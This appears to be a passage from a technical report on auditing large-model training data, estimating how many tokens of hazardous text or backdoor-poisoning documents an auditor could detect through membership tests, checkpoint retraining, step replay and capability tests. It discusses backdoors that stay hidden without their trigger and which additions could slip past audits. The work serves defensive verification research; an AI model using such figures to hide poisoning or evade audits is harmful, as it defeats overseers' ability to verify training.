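An auditor who suspects that the developer used a whole collection can combine the scores of its documents. Suppose the scores of unseen documents follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, and training on a document raises its score by *d*′*σ* on average without changing the spread. The difference between a trained-on score and an unseen one then has mean *d*′*σ* and standard deviation √2*σ*. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

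AUC = Φ(*d*′/√2), and therefore *d*′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Now suppose the auditor averages the scores of *N* documents and compares the result with the average for matched unseen controls. If the scores are independent, the standard deviation of the average falls to *σ*/√*N*, so training on all *N* documents moves it by √*N* *d*′ standard deviations. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% means setting the alarm level 3.09 standard deviations above the unseen average. The auditor has an even chance of detecting the collection when √*N* *d*′ equals 3.09, so

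*N* = (3.09/*d*′)²

| AUC for one document | *d*′ | Documents for a 50% chance of detection | Documents for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.035 | 7,600 | 15,200 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 300 | 600 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 75 | 150 |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 18 | 35 |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 7 | 14 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 3 | 6 |

These figures assume that the auditor knows the average for unseen documents exactly. An auditor who must estimate it from only as many controls as suspected documents would need twice as many suspected documents, and an equal number of controls.

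For the biographies in the 8-billion-weight Hubble model, the formula gives the number of documents needed for detection as about 150 if each appeared once, 21 if four times, and four if 16 times. Even at 16 copies, where the AUC is 0.892, a test on a single biography would have only about a 9% chance of detection at the same false-alarm rate.

The formula also assumes that the developer used every document on the list. If the developer used only a fraction *f* of them, the average moves *f* times as much, and the auditor must test 1/*f*² times as many documents. With an AUC of 0.55 and *f* = 0.1, the list would need about 30,000 documents, including 3,000 that the developer had used. Adding loosely related documents to the list can therefore weaken the test.

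### How far the formula holds

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, measured the effect of combining documents. They used 1,000 documents known to be in the training data and 1,000 known not to be to learn how to merge several weak tests into a single score. They then compared each collection's scores with those of known unseen text.

Under the assumptions above, the AUC for telling apart whole collections of *N* documents should be Φ(√*N* Φ⁻¹(AUC)), where the AUC inside the formula is the one for single documents. The table compares this prediction with their results for the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, treating each passage as one document.

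| Source | AUC for one passage | Predicted AUC for 500 documents | Measured AUC for 500 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.557 | 0.999 | 0.943 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.514 | 0.78 | 0.709 |
| Court opinions | 0.526 | 0.93 | 0.551 |

The test worked well for scientific papers, which are probably closest to what an auditor of hazardous biology would hold. For court opinions, it was only slightly better than guessing. The comparison is rough because the results varied a lot between random seeds and most documents contained more than one passage. Elsewhere, Puerto and colleagues give a lower passage AUC for the arXiv papers, 0.528, which would predict 0.94. They found that combining documents helped little when the AUC for one passage was below about 0.51.

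One possible reason for the shortfall is that the scores are not independent. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* documents provide only as much evidence as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/*ρ*. With a correlation of just 0.01, no list could provide more evidence than 100 independent documents, which is too few if the AUC is 0.55. Papers on the same narrow subject could easily have correlated scores, because a model that has learned the subject's vocabulary from permitted text will predict all of them better.

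Poorly matched controls are more dangerous because they can produce false accusations. If the listed documents are 0.05 standard deviations easier to predict than the controls, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 1.3% with 300 documents and to 36% with 3,000, because a larger sample also makes this irrelevant difference easier to detect. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, found that differences between subject areas can look like evidence of training. It also found that a few dozen documents can be enough to support a claim that a developer used a whole collection, although most long documents remain hard to identify individually.

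Good controls may be hard to find for hazardous subjects. Any published paper might have been in the training data, and papers written after training ended differ in date and topic. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating synthetic controls, but the test might then detect the difference between human and machine writing. Unpublished papers from the same laboratories and years would be better, if the auditor could get them.

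The test in *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) combines evidence from many passages, using a small set of documents that the auditor already knows were or were not in the training data, perhaps from the developer. An auditor with a training transcript has many more such documents than an outsider, because the auditor can confirm with other tests that the developer trained on most of the declared data. But that test may behave differently on specialist papers than on ordinary web pages.

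A combined score also does not identify which documents the developer used. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, instead select a subset of the list and limit the expected share of wrong selections. They compare each document with *n* known unseen ones and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of unseen documents that look at least as familiar to the model) / (*n* + 1)

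If four of 999 unseen documents look at least as familiar to the model as the document being tested, *p* is 0.5%. The method then estimates how much of the auditor's list the developer used and chooses a cut-off that keeps the share of wrong selections below a set limit. In one experiment with a 5% limit, 4.94% of selections were wrong, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

The guarantee depends on the unseen documents coming from the same distribution as the unused documents on the list. It also doesn't ensure that the method selects anything, and when the AUC is close to 0.5, it may select nothing because no document stands out enough. The experiment used Wikipedia articles from before and after a cut-off date, so the method would probably find fewer documents in an audit.

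### What intermediate checkpoints add

A model's improvement on a document fades, so a finished model may retain little trace of text from early in training. Wei and colleagues trained six additional 1-billion-weight models with the inserted texts in only one part of the run. A model trained on the texts only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of the run, while one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout.

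Wei and colleagues followed two measures across checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps. For texts inserted 256 times, both measures rose while the copies were appearing in training, peaked when the copies stopped, and then declined. An auditor who tests every checkpoint could therefore find text that is no longer detectable in the finished model. Duan and colleagues likewise found that tests on intermediate checkpoints worked noticeably better on text from the most recent steps.

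Two successive checkpoints should be more informative than one, because the memorization delta between them removes most of the effect of a document's difficulty. The likelihood-ratio attack needs many reference models to estimate that effect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) similarly compares a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it started from. It focuses on tokens that the fine-tuned model still predicts wrongly, because training on a document tends to raise the probability of the right token even when the model's prediction stays wrong.

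Nobody appears to have published an AUC for this comparison on individual documents in pretraining. Wang and colleagues scored one checkpoint at a time, and their trained-on text came from anywhere in the first 97,000 steps. But we can estimate the AUC indirectly from the memorization test of Choi and colleagues. In the Pythia model with 1 billion weights, using checkpoints 5,000 steps apart, trained-on documents fell below the cut-off about a twentieth as often as unseen ones. If 10% of unseen documents fell below the cut-off, about 0.5% of trained-on ones did. Under the bell-curve assumptions, this gives a *d*′ of about 1.3 and an AUC of about 0.82.

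The loss test on a single checkpoint of a Pythia model of the same size had an AUC of 0.513, at which an auditor would need about 4,500 documents for an even chance of detection. If the estimated AUC of 0.82 is right, six documents would be enough. That estimate assumes a particular cut-off and extrapolates from the lowest few percent of scores to all the others. It also describes ordinary declared text, and specialist papers might behave differently. Anyone with public checkpoints and the order of the training data could measure this AUC directly, and the result would be very useful for designing audits.

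Retraining a segment could provide an even better comparison. A rerun on the declared data produces a model that was not trained on any undeclared document in that segment but is otherwise almost identical to the reported checkpoint. If the reported checkpoint predicts the listed papers better than the rerun, by more than hardware noise can explain, the developer probably trained on them or on something similar. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* reports that, with an exact counterfactual, its paired test needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detection. The auditor would still have to choose the right segment to rerun.

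### How closely the list must match the text used

All these tests can miss a document that differs slightly from the auditor's copy. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in passages the models had trained on. The tests then classified those passages as unseen, often more confidently than they did passages that really were unseen.

Wei and colleagues also trained two models on paraphrases of the biographies instead of identical copies. When the prompt contained the rest of a biography and a choice of answers, the 8-billion-weight model picked the right detail 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. When the prompt contained only a name, training on paraphrases gave better results than training on copies at high repeat counts. But neither model could answer test questions it had seen only in paraphrase. Wei and colleagues report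 membership tests only for models trained on identical copies, so it is unclear how well an auditor with the original biographies could have detected the paraphrases.

The auditor may be able to detect a large addition without having any of the added documents. Hubble models trained on the inserted biographies also assigned higher probabilities to biographies they had never seen, because they had learned the format and typical contents. Similarly, a model trained on thousands of undeclared papers might become better at predicting other papers in the field. An auditor could look for this by comparing how well the reported checkpoint and a rerun predict a broad sample of papers from the field. A few added documents would probably improve these predictions too little for this to work.

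A positive result may also have an innocent explanation. Permitted web pages can quote or summarize a hazardous paper, and a model trained only on those pages may predict parts of the paper unusually well. Searching the declared data for long passages from the paper would help the auditor tell permitted quotation from an undeclared addition.

A negative result is harder to interpret. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* treats a test that finds no significant difference as inconclusive, not as evidence that the developer left the documents out. To conclude more, the auditor would have to show that the test would probably have found the documents if the developer had used them. The auditor could, for example, retrain a segment with some of the listed documents added and check whether the test detects them.

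## The two thresholds on one scale

The amount of text that changes a model is easiest to compare with the amount each check can find when both are measured in tokens and as shares of a segment.

### The harmful amounts in tokens

The table expresses the amounts from earlier sections as shares of one segment in two training runs. The first is the GPT-2 run of Choi and colleagues, which has 491.5 million tokens per segment. The second is a hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens, divided into 150 segments of 100 billion each. That length is plausible because OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra's training text has 10 trillion tokens or more, and the number of segments is close to the 143 in the published Pythia runs.

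| What the model learns | Tokens | Share of a GPT-2 segment | Share of a 100-billion-token segment | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.085% | 0.0004% | Measured, 600 million to 13 billion weights |
| One fact | 20,000 | 0.004% | 0.00002% | Measured, 360 million weights |
| Ten decisive facts | 200,000 | 0.04% | 0.0002% | Extrapolated from one fact |
| A whole field, low figure | 300 million | 61% | 0.3% | Measured, but not enough in fine-tuning |
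| A whole field, high figure | 5 billion | Ten segments | 5% | Extrapolated from what a filter removed |

The low figure for a field is the amount of text that failed to restore the model's missing biology knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*, so it is probably too low for a broad subject. The high figure is a rough estimate of how much hazardous text the unfiltered model was trained on, from which it learned a modest amount. The model trained on 265 books falls between them, since its training made two passes over 455 million tokens.

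The figure for a backdoor may be too low if the behaviour has to survive post-training. Hu and colleagues trained five models, each with 250 short poisoned documents totalling about 50,000 tokens, and none issued the harmful command after post-training. With 50,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. These were single runs with different amounts of clean text, so they don't establish a threshold. But an auditor worried about lasting harmful actions should also consider additions of 10 million to 100 million tokens.

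### The GPT-2 audit

The smallest addition that Choi and colleagues tested in the GPT-2 run was 5% of a segment, or 24.6 million tokens. The 250 backdoor documents contain about 58 times less text. Retraining might detect an addition that small, but no experiment has shown that it can. At the invented noise level from the section on weight comparisons, the documents would move the reported checkpoint only about 0.04% farther from the rerun than noise alone would.

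Nobody has tried to implant this backdoor in that GPT-2 model, which has 124 million weights. The smallest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 600 million. Even if GPT-2 needed four times as many documents, they would contain one-fifteenth as much text as the smallest addition tested.

Souly and colleagues scattered their documents at random. Doing the same in the GPT-2 run would put about 14 documents, or 23,000 tokens, in each segment. That is about a thousandth of the smallest addition tested. Any segment that was rerun would include some of the added text, but the text's effect on the weights would be even harder to distinguish from noise.

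Larger additions would be much easier to find. Ten million tokens make up 2% of a segment, still less than half the smallest addition tested. One hundred million make up 20%, which lies between the two sizes that retraining detected. Even if spread evenly, 5 billion tokens would give every segment 57% more text than declared, and rerunning any one segment should reveal the difference. So a developer could not teach a model of this size a broad field this way without failing the audit, unless the field took far less text than estimated.

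### Why longer runs widen the gap

Suppose a run has *T* declared tokens in *m* equal segments, and the developer adds *d* undeclared tokens to one segment. The addition's share of that segment is

*dm*/*T*

If *d* and *m* stay the same while *T* grows tenfold, the share falls to a tenth of its previous value. The next table assumes that retraining can detect an addition of 1/32 of a segment, or 3.1%, the smallest share that Choi and colleagues tested. They tested it only in the smallest Pythia model, so the other two rows are extrapolations.

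| Run | Tokens per segment | Smallest detectable addition | Compared with 420,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 491.5 million | 15.4 million | 37 times as much |
| Pythia | 2.1 billion | 66 million | 156 times as much |
| Hypothetical 15-trillion-token run | 100 billion | 3.1 billion | 7,400 times as much |

In the longest run, 300 million tokens in a single segment would also fall below the detectable share, by a factor of ten. Five billion tokens would exceed it if they all fell in one segment, but if spread evenly over the run, they would add only 0.03% to each segment, about 1/90 of the smallest share tested.

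The table depends on two assumptions. One is that the harmful amount stays constant as runs grow. Souly and colleagues found this for gibberish in runs of up to 260 billion tokens, but a run of 15 trillion is 58 times as long. For facts, the evidence favours a minimum frequency over a fixed count, at least in long runs. Gaber and colleagues' 20,000 tokens per fact were 0.00028% of their training data. At the same frequency, a fact would take about 42 million tokens in a run of 15 trillion, but these would still be only 0.00028% of each segment, about 1/11,000 of the smallest share tested. So retraining with ordinary noise has not been shown to detect one added fact in a long run, whether the model needs a fixed count or a fixed frequency.

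The other assumption is that retraining detects a fixed share of a segment. Choi and colleagues never found the point at which detection fails, so their results are also consistent with retraining detecting a fixed number of tokens. If it could detect 24.6 million tokens in a segment of any length, it could detect 5 billion tokens even when they were spread over all 150 segments, at 33 million each. The 250 backdoor documents would still contain 58 times too few tokens. So the uncertainty about how sensitivity changes with scale matters much more for a whole field than for a backdoor.

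### What closer checkpoints would change

Saving checkpoints more often makes each segment shorter, so the same addition becomes a larger share of it. For 420,000 tokens to be at least 3% of a segment, the segment can contain at most 14 million. The GPT-2 run would need about 630 checkpoints instead of 18, which is practical for such a small model. The 15-trillion-token run would need about 1.07 million. With batches of 4 million tokens, as in OLMo, that is a checkpoint every three or four steps. If the model had 405 billion weights, the checkpoints would fill about 870,000 terabytes, compared with about 120 terabytes for 150 checkpoints.

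The auditor would also have to find the affected segment among about a million. Measuring how far the weights moved in each segment requires no training, but a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would flag about 1,070 unaffected segments. Rerunning those would take 0.1% of the whole run's compute, so false alarms alone would not make the search impractical. A more serious difficulty is that the distance the weights move in three or four steps may vary by more than 3% from one segment to the next. Choi and colleagues tested segments of 1,000 steps or more, in which much of that variation averages out.

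Closer checkpoints do not raise the share when the added text is spread evenly. With *m* segments, each contains *d*/*m* added tokens and *T*/*m* declared ones. The share is then

(*d*/*m*) / (*T*/*m*) = *d*/*T*

The number of segments cancels out. For the backdoor documents in the 15-trillion-token run, *d*/*T* is 0.0000028%, however many checkpoints the developer saves.

This calculation assumes that the added text is spread evenly, but it comes in whole documents. When checkpoints are very close together, most segments contain no added document and a few contain one. A backdoor document averages 1,680 tokens, so one would make up 3% of a segment, the smallest share tested, only if the segment were as short as 56,000 tokens. That is about a ninth of a single step in the GPT-2 run, so even with a checkpoint after every step, each document would fall below that share.

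Shorter segments could also help because rounding differences have less time to grow. As described earlier, Su and colleagues could detect a single changed token after one step of post-training. If pretraining behaves similarly, an auditor could detect a much smaller share by comparing over one step than over 1,000. An experiment that varied both the size of the addition and the segment length would show how much an auditor gains from shorter segments.

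Choi and colleagues suggest a way to get more closely spaced checkpoints after training has ended. The auditor would ask the developer to retrain a chosen segment on its own machines, save checkpoints more often, and submit them for the same tests. This could be repeated on shorter and shorter stretches until one was short enough for the auditor to rerun. The auditor would need less compute and specialized hardware, but the method would not by itself reveal a small addition, because the retrained segment only has to end close to the original checkpoint, within the tolerance for noise. If the original segment contained 250 extra documents, an honest rerun without them might well end that close.

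### Checks that can find a few hundred documents

If training repeats exactly, the auditor can detect an addition of any size by rerunning a segment that contains some of it. Suppose the 250 documents are scattered at random over the 150 segments of the large run. The chance that two randomly chosen segments contain none of them is (148/150)²⁵⁰, or about 3.5%. Rerunning two random segments, 1.3% of the run, would give the auditor about a 96% chance of detecting the addition. With ordinary noise, the same two reruns would probably not detect it.

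Replaying 1% of individual steps has about a 92% chance of catching the same scattered documents, as calculated earlier, and this chance does not fall as the run gets longer. The detection threshold is a number of affected steps, and the acquisition threshold for gibberish is a number of documents, so adding clean data does not widen the gap between them.

The amount of replay still grows with the run. One percent of 15 trillion tokens is 150 billion, or 17 times the GPT-2 run. An auditor who could replay only 8.8 billion tokens would cover 0.06% of the steps and have a 14% chance of catching the 250 documents. In Liu and Sharma's system, the developer's machines do the replaying during training, so the developer supplies most of the compute.

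Replay is even more likely to find text that teaches a single fact. In Gaber and colleagues' experiment, the model needed 1,000 exposures to learn a fact, totaling only 20,000 tokens. If each exposure falls in a different step, replaying 1% of steps has more than a 99.9% chance of including at least one. The chance is lower if the exposures fall in fewer steps.

These results depend on exact repetition, which Su and colleagues consider difficult to deploy in optimized training systems. Liu and Sharma's records also depend on their sealed program. Nguyen and colleagues don't need exact repetition because they train a reference model and allow for noise. But their method rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs, depending on the type of network, and required 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work from the auditor as retraining the whole model.

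Membership tests can work on ordinary checkpoints, but the auditor needs the right documents. In the Hubble model with 8 billion weights, the AUC for book passages was 0.545 when the training data contained one copy of each passage and 0.620 when it contained four. Under the formula for pooled evidence, an auditor testing 250 passages at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would have a 29% chance of detection with one copy and over 99.9% with four. That model trained on 500 billion tokens. Its developers found that longer training weakens memorization, so the chances would probably be lower in a run of 15 trillion tokens.

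For a whole field, the auditor may have many more documents, such as the 24,453 papers that *Deep Ignorance* used for fine-tuning. If the developer trained on all of them once and the AUC is 0.55, a pooled test of independent scores would almost certainly detect the training. If the scores have the correlation of 0.01 considered earlier, the chance falls to about 9%. The auditor would therefore need to measure this correlation on papers the model is known not to have seen.

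An auditor can also question staff, and Baker and colleagues include both interviews and whistleblower programs among their layers of verification. These could reveal an addition of any size, and they do not become less sensitive as training runs grow. Their effectiveness is hard to estimate because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are to the developer.

### Whether capability tests would reveal the addition

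An auditor may be able to test the model's abilities instead of looking for the added text. If there was enough text to matter, the model should be able to do something it otherwise could not, and the test should show this. The case for this approach is strongest when the text covers a whole field. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model scored 11.9 points higher than the strongly filtered one on the harder version of the biology test.

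With 868 questions and a score near the guessing rate of 25%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. An auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% and wants a 90% chance of detection needs the score to rise by about 5.3 points, a little under half the difference between those two models. The auditor must also know what an honestly filtered model would score. The two filtered models in the study differed by 2.4 points, so a small rise could reflect a different filter.

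Nobody knows how much text would produce a rise of 5.3 points. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved how much data a model needs to learn a dangerous capability, of what quality, and how this changes with scale. It also lists as unresolved when models can learn such a capability from innocuous text. If they can, a high score does not prove that the developer added hazardous text. The score would still matter to anyone deciding whether to release the model, because the model can do harm wherever it learned the subject.

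A general test is too insensitive to detect whether a model has learned a few decisive facts, since learning ten of them would raise its score by only about 0.8 points. Ten questions on exactly those facts would be enough, because a model that guesses among four answers has only about a 0.04% chance of getting eight or more right. The auditor therefore needs an expert to identify which facts matter, and questions that do not themselves spread hazardous information.

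Capability tests miss backdoors because a backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. After pretraining, Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, the more effectively poisoned models chose the right first word of a computer command 67.2% of the time, and the clean model did so 64.6% of the time. On ordinary command-line requests, these poisoned models never issued the harmful command. An auditor cannot find even a three-token trigger by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows 8 quadrillion three-token sequences.

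Even an auditor who knows the trigger might miss the poisoning. In the run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the 4-billion-weight agent issued the command in only 0.07% of individual attempts. An auditor would need about 4,300 attempts, each on a randomly chosen prompt, for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

Some backdoors also activate without their trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues found that clean examples teach a model to restrict the behaviour to the trigger, and that a model trained on too few of them is easy to detect. Almost all pretraining text is clean, so an auditor should not expect a backdoor learned in pretraining to activate without its trigger.

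A test can also miss knowledge if the auditor runs it at the wrong time or does not bring out everything the model can do. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining models with 500 million to 4 billion weights on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of questions from a mathematics test and a coding test into the first 2 billion tokens. Scores on those tests rose sharply, then fell as training continued, and by the end the improvement could be close to zero. An auditor with intermediate checkpoints could catch the temporary rise by testing each one.

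But a model whose score has returned to normal may still retain some of what it learned. Kocyigit and Yildirim found that larger models trained with reinforcement learning gained more general abilities from the leaked questions, and they recommend checking for contamination again after post-training. The auditor should therefore also test the model after post-training, and after fine-tuning it on the subject, as *Deep Ignorance* did. Failing to bring out the ability gives only limited assurance, because someone else may try harder or use a better method.

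Choi and colleagues make a related point in their case for auditing training data: a developer can hide what a model can do, and an auditor who knows the data can choose better tests. If the declared data leave out the hazardous text, the auditor also loses that guidance and is more likely to test for the wrong abilities.

### Which additions could go unseen

The next table compares the four kinds of learning with each check in the hypothetical run of 15 trillion tokens. "Measured" means an experiment tested a comparable case in a smaller run, "extrapolated" means the result follows from such experiments under the assumptions above, and "unknown" means the evidence doesn't support an estimate. For replay, the table assumes that the repetition is exact and that the text is scattered over many steps.

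| Addition | Memorization test | Retraining with ordinary noise | Replay of 1% of steps | Pooled membership test | Capability test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 420,000 tokens | Extrapolated: misses it | Unknown: 7,400 times below the smallest share tested | Measured: about 92% | Unknown: auditor would need the documents | Measured: no sign without the trigger |
| One fact, 20,000 tokens | Extrapolated: misses it | Unknown: 156,000 times below | Extrapolated: over 99.9% | Unknown: no test on such short texts | Extrapolated: works only if the auditor asks about it |
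| Ten decisive facts, 200,000 tokens | Extrapolated: misses them | Unknown: 15,600 times below | Extrapolated: over 99.9% | Unknown: same reason | Extrapolated: 0.8 points on a general test |
| Whole field, 300 million to 5 billion tokens | Measured: missed 246 million | Unknown at 300 million; extrapolated at 5 billion: found if in one rerun segment | Extrapolated: over 99.9% | Extrapolated: 9% to near certainty | Measured: 11.9 points at roughly 5 billion |

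A set of added documents large enough to implant a simple backdoor could pass an audit of ordinary checkpoints, and a capability test would not make up for this. The backdoor might not survive post-training, but an auditor cannot assume that it won't. To rule out such an addition with reasonable confidence, the auditor would need exact replay or a trustworthy record of every training step.

For one fact or a short list, the answer is also probably yes, though the amount of text needed is less certain. The experiments used small models, and a long run might require thousands of times as much text to teach the same fact. Even then, the added text would be a far smaller share of the data than any detected by retraining. The auditor can also have an expert choose the facts that matter most and test the model on them directly, which is not possible for backdoors.

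Whether an audit can detect enough text to teach a model a whole field depends on the length of the training run. In a run the size of GPT-2's, that text would make up so much of the training data that retraining should reveal it. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, retraining might miss a few billion extra tokens, but a well-designed test would probably reveal the model's new knowledge. The least certain case is adding a few hundred million tokens to the training of a large model that already knows the neighbouring permitted science. No experiment has shown how much such a model would learn from them, or whether a checkpoint audit would detect them.
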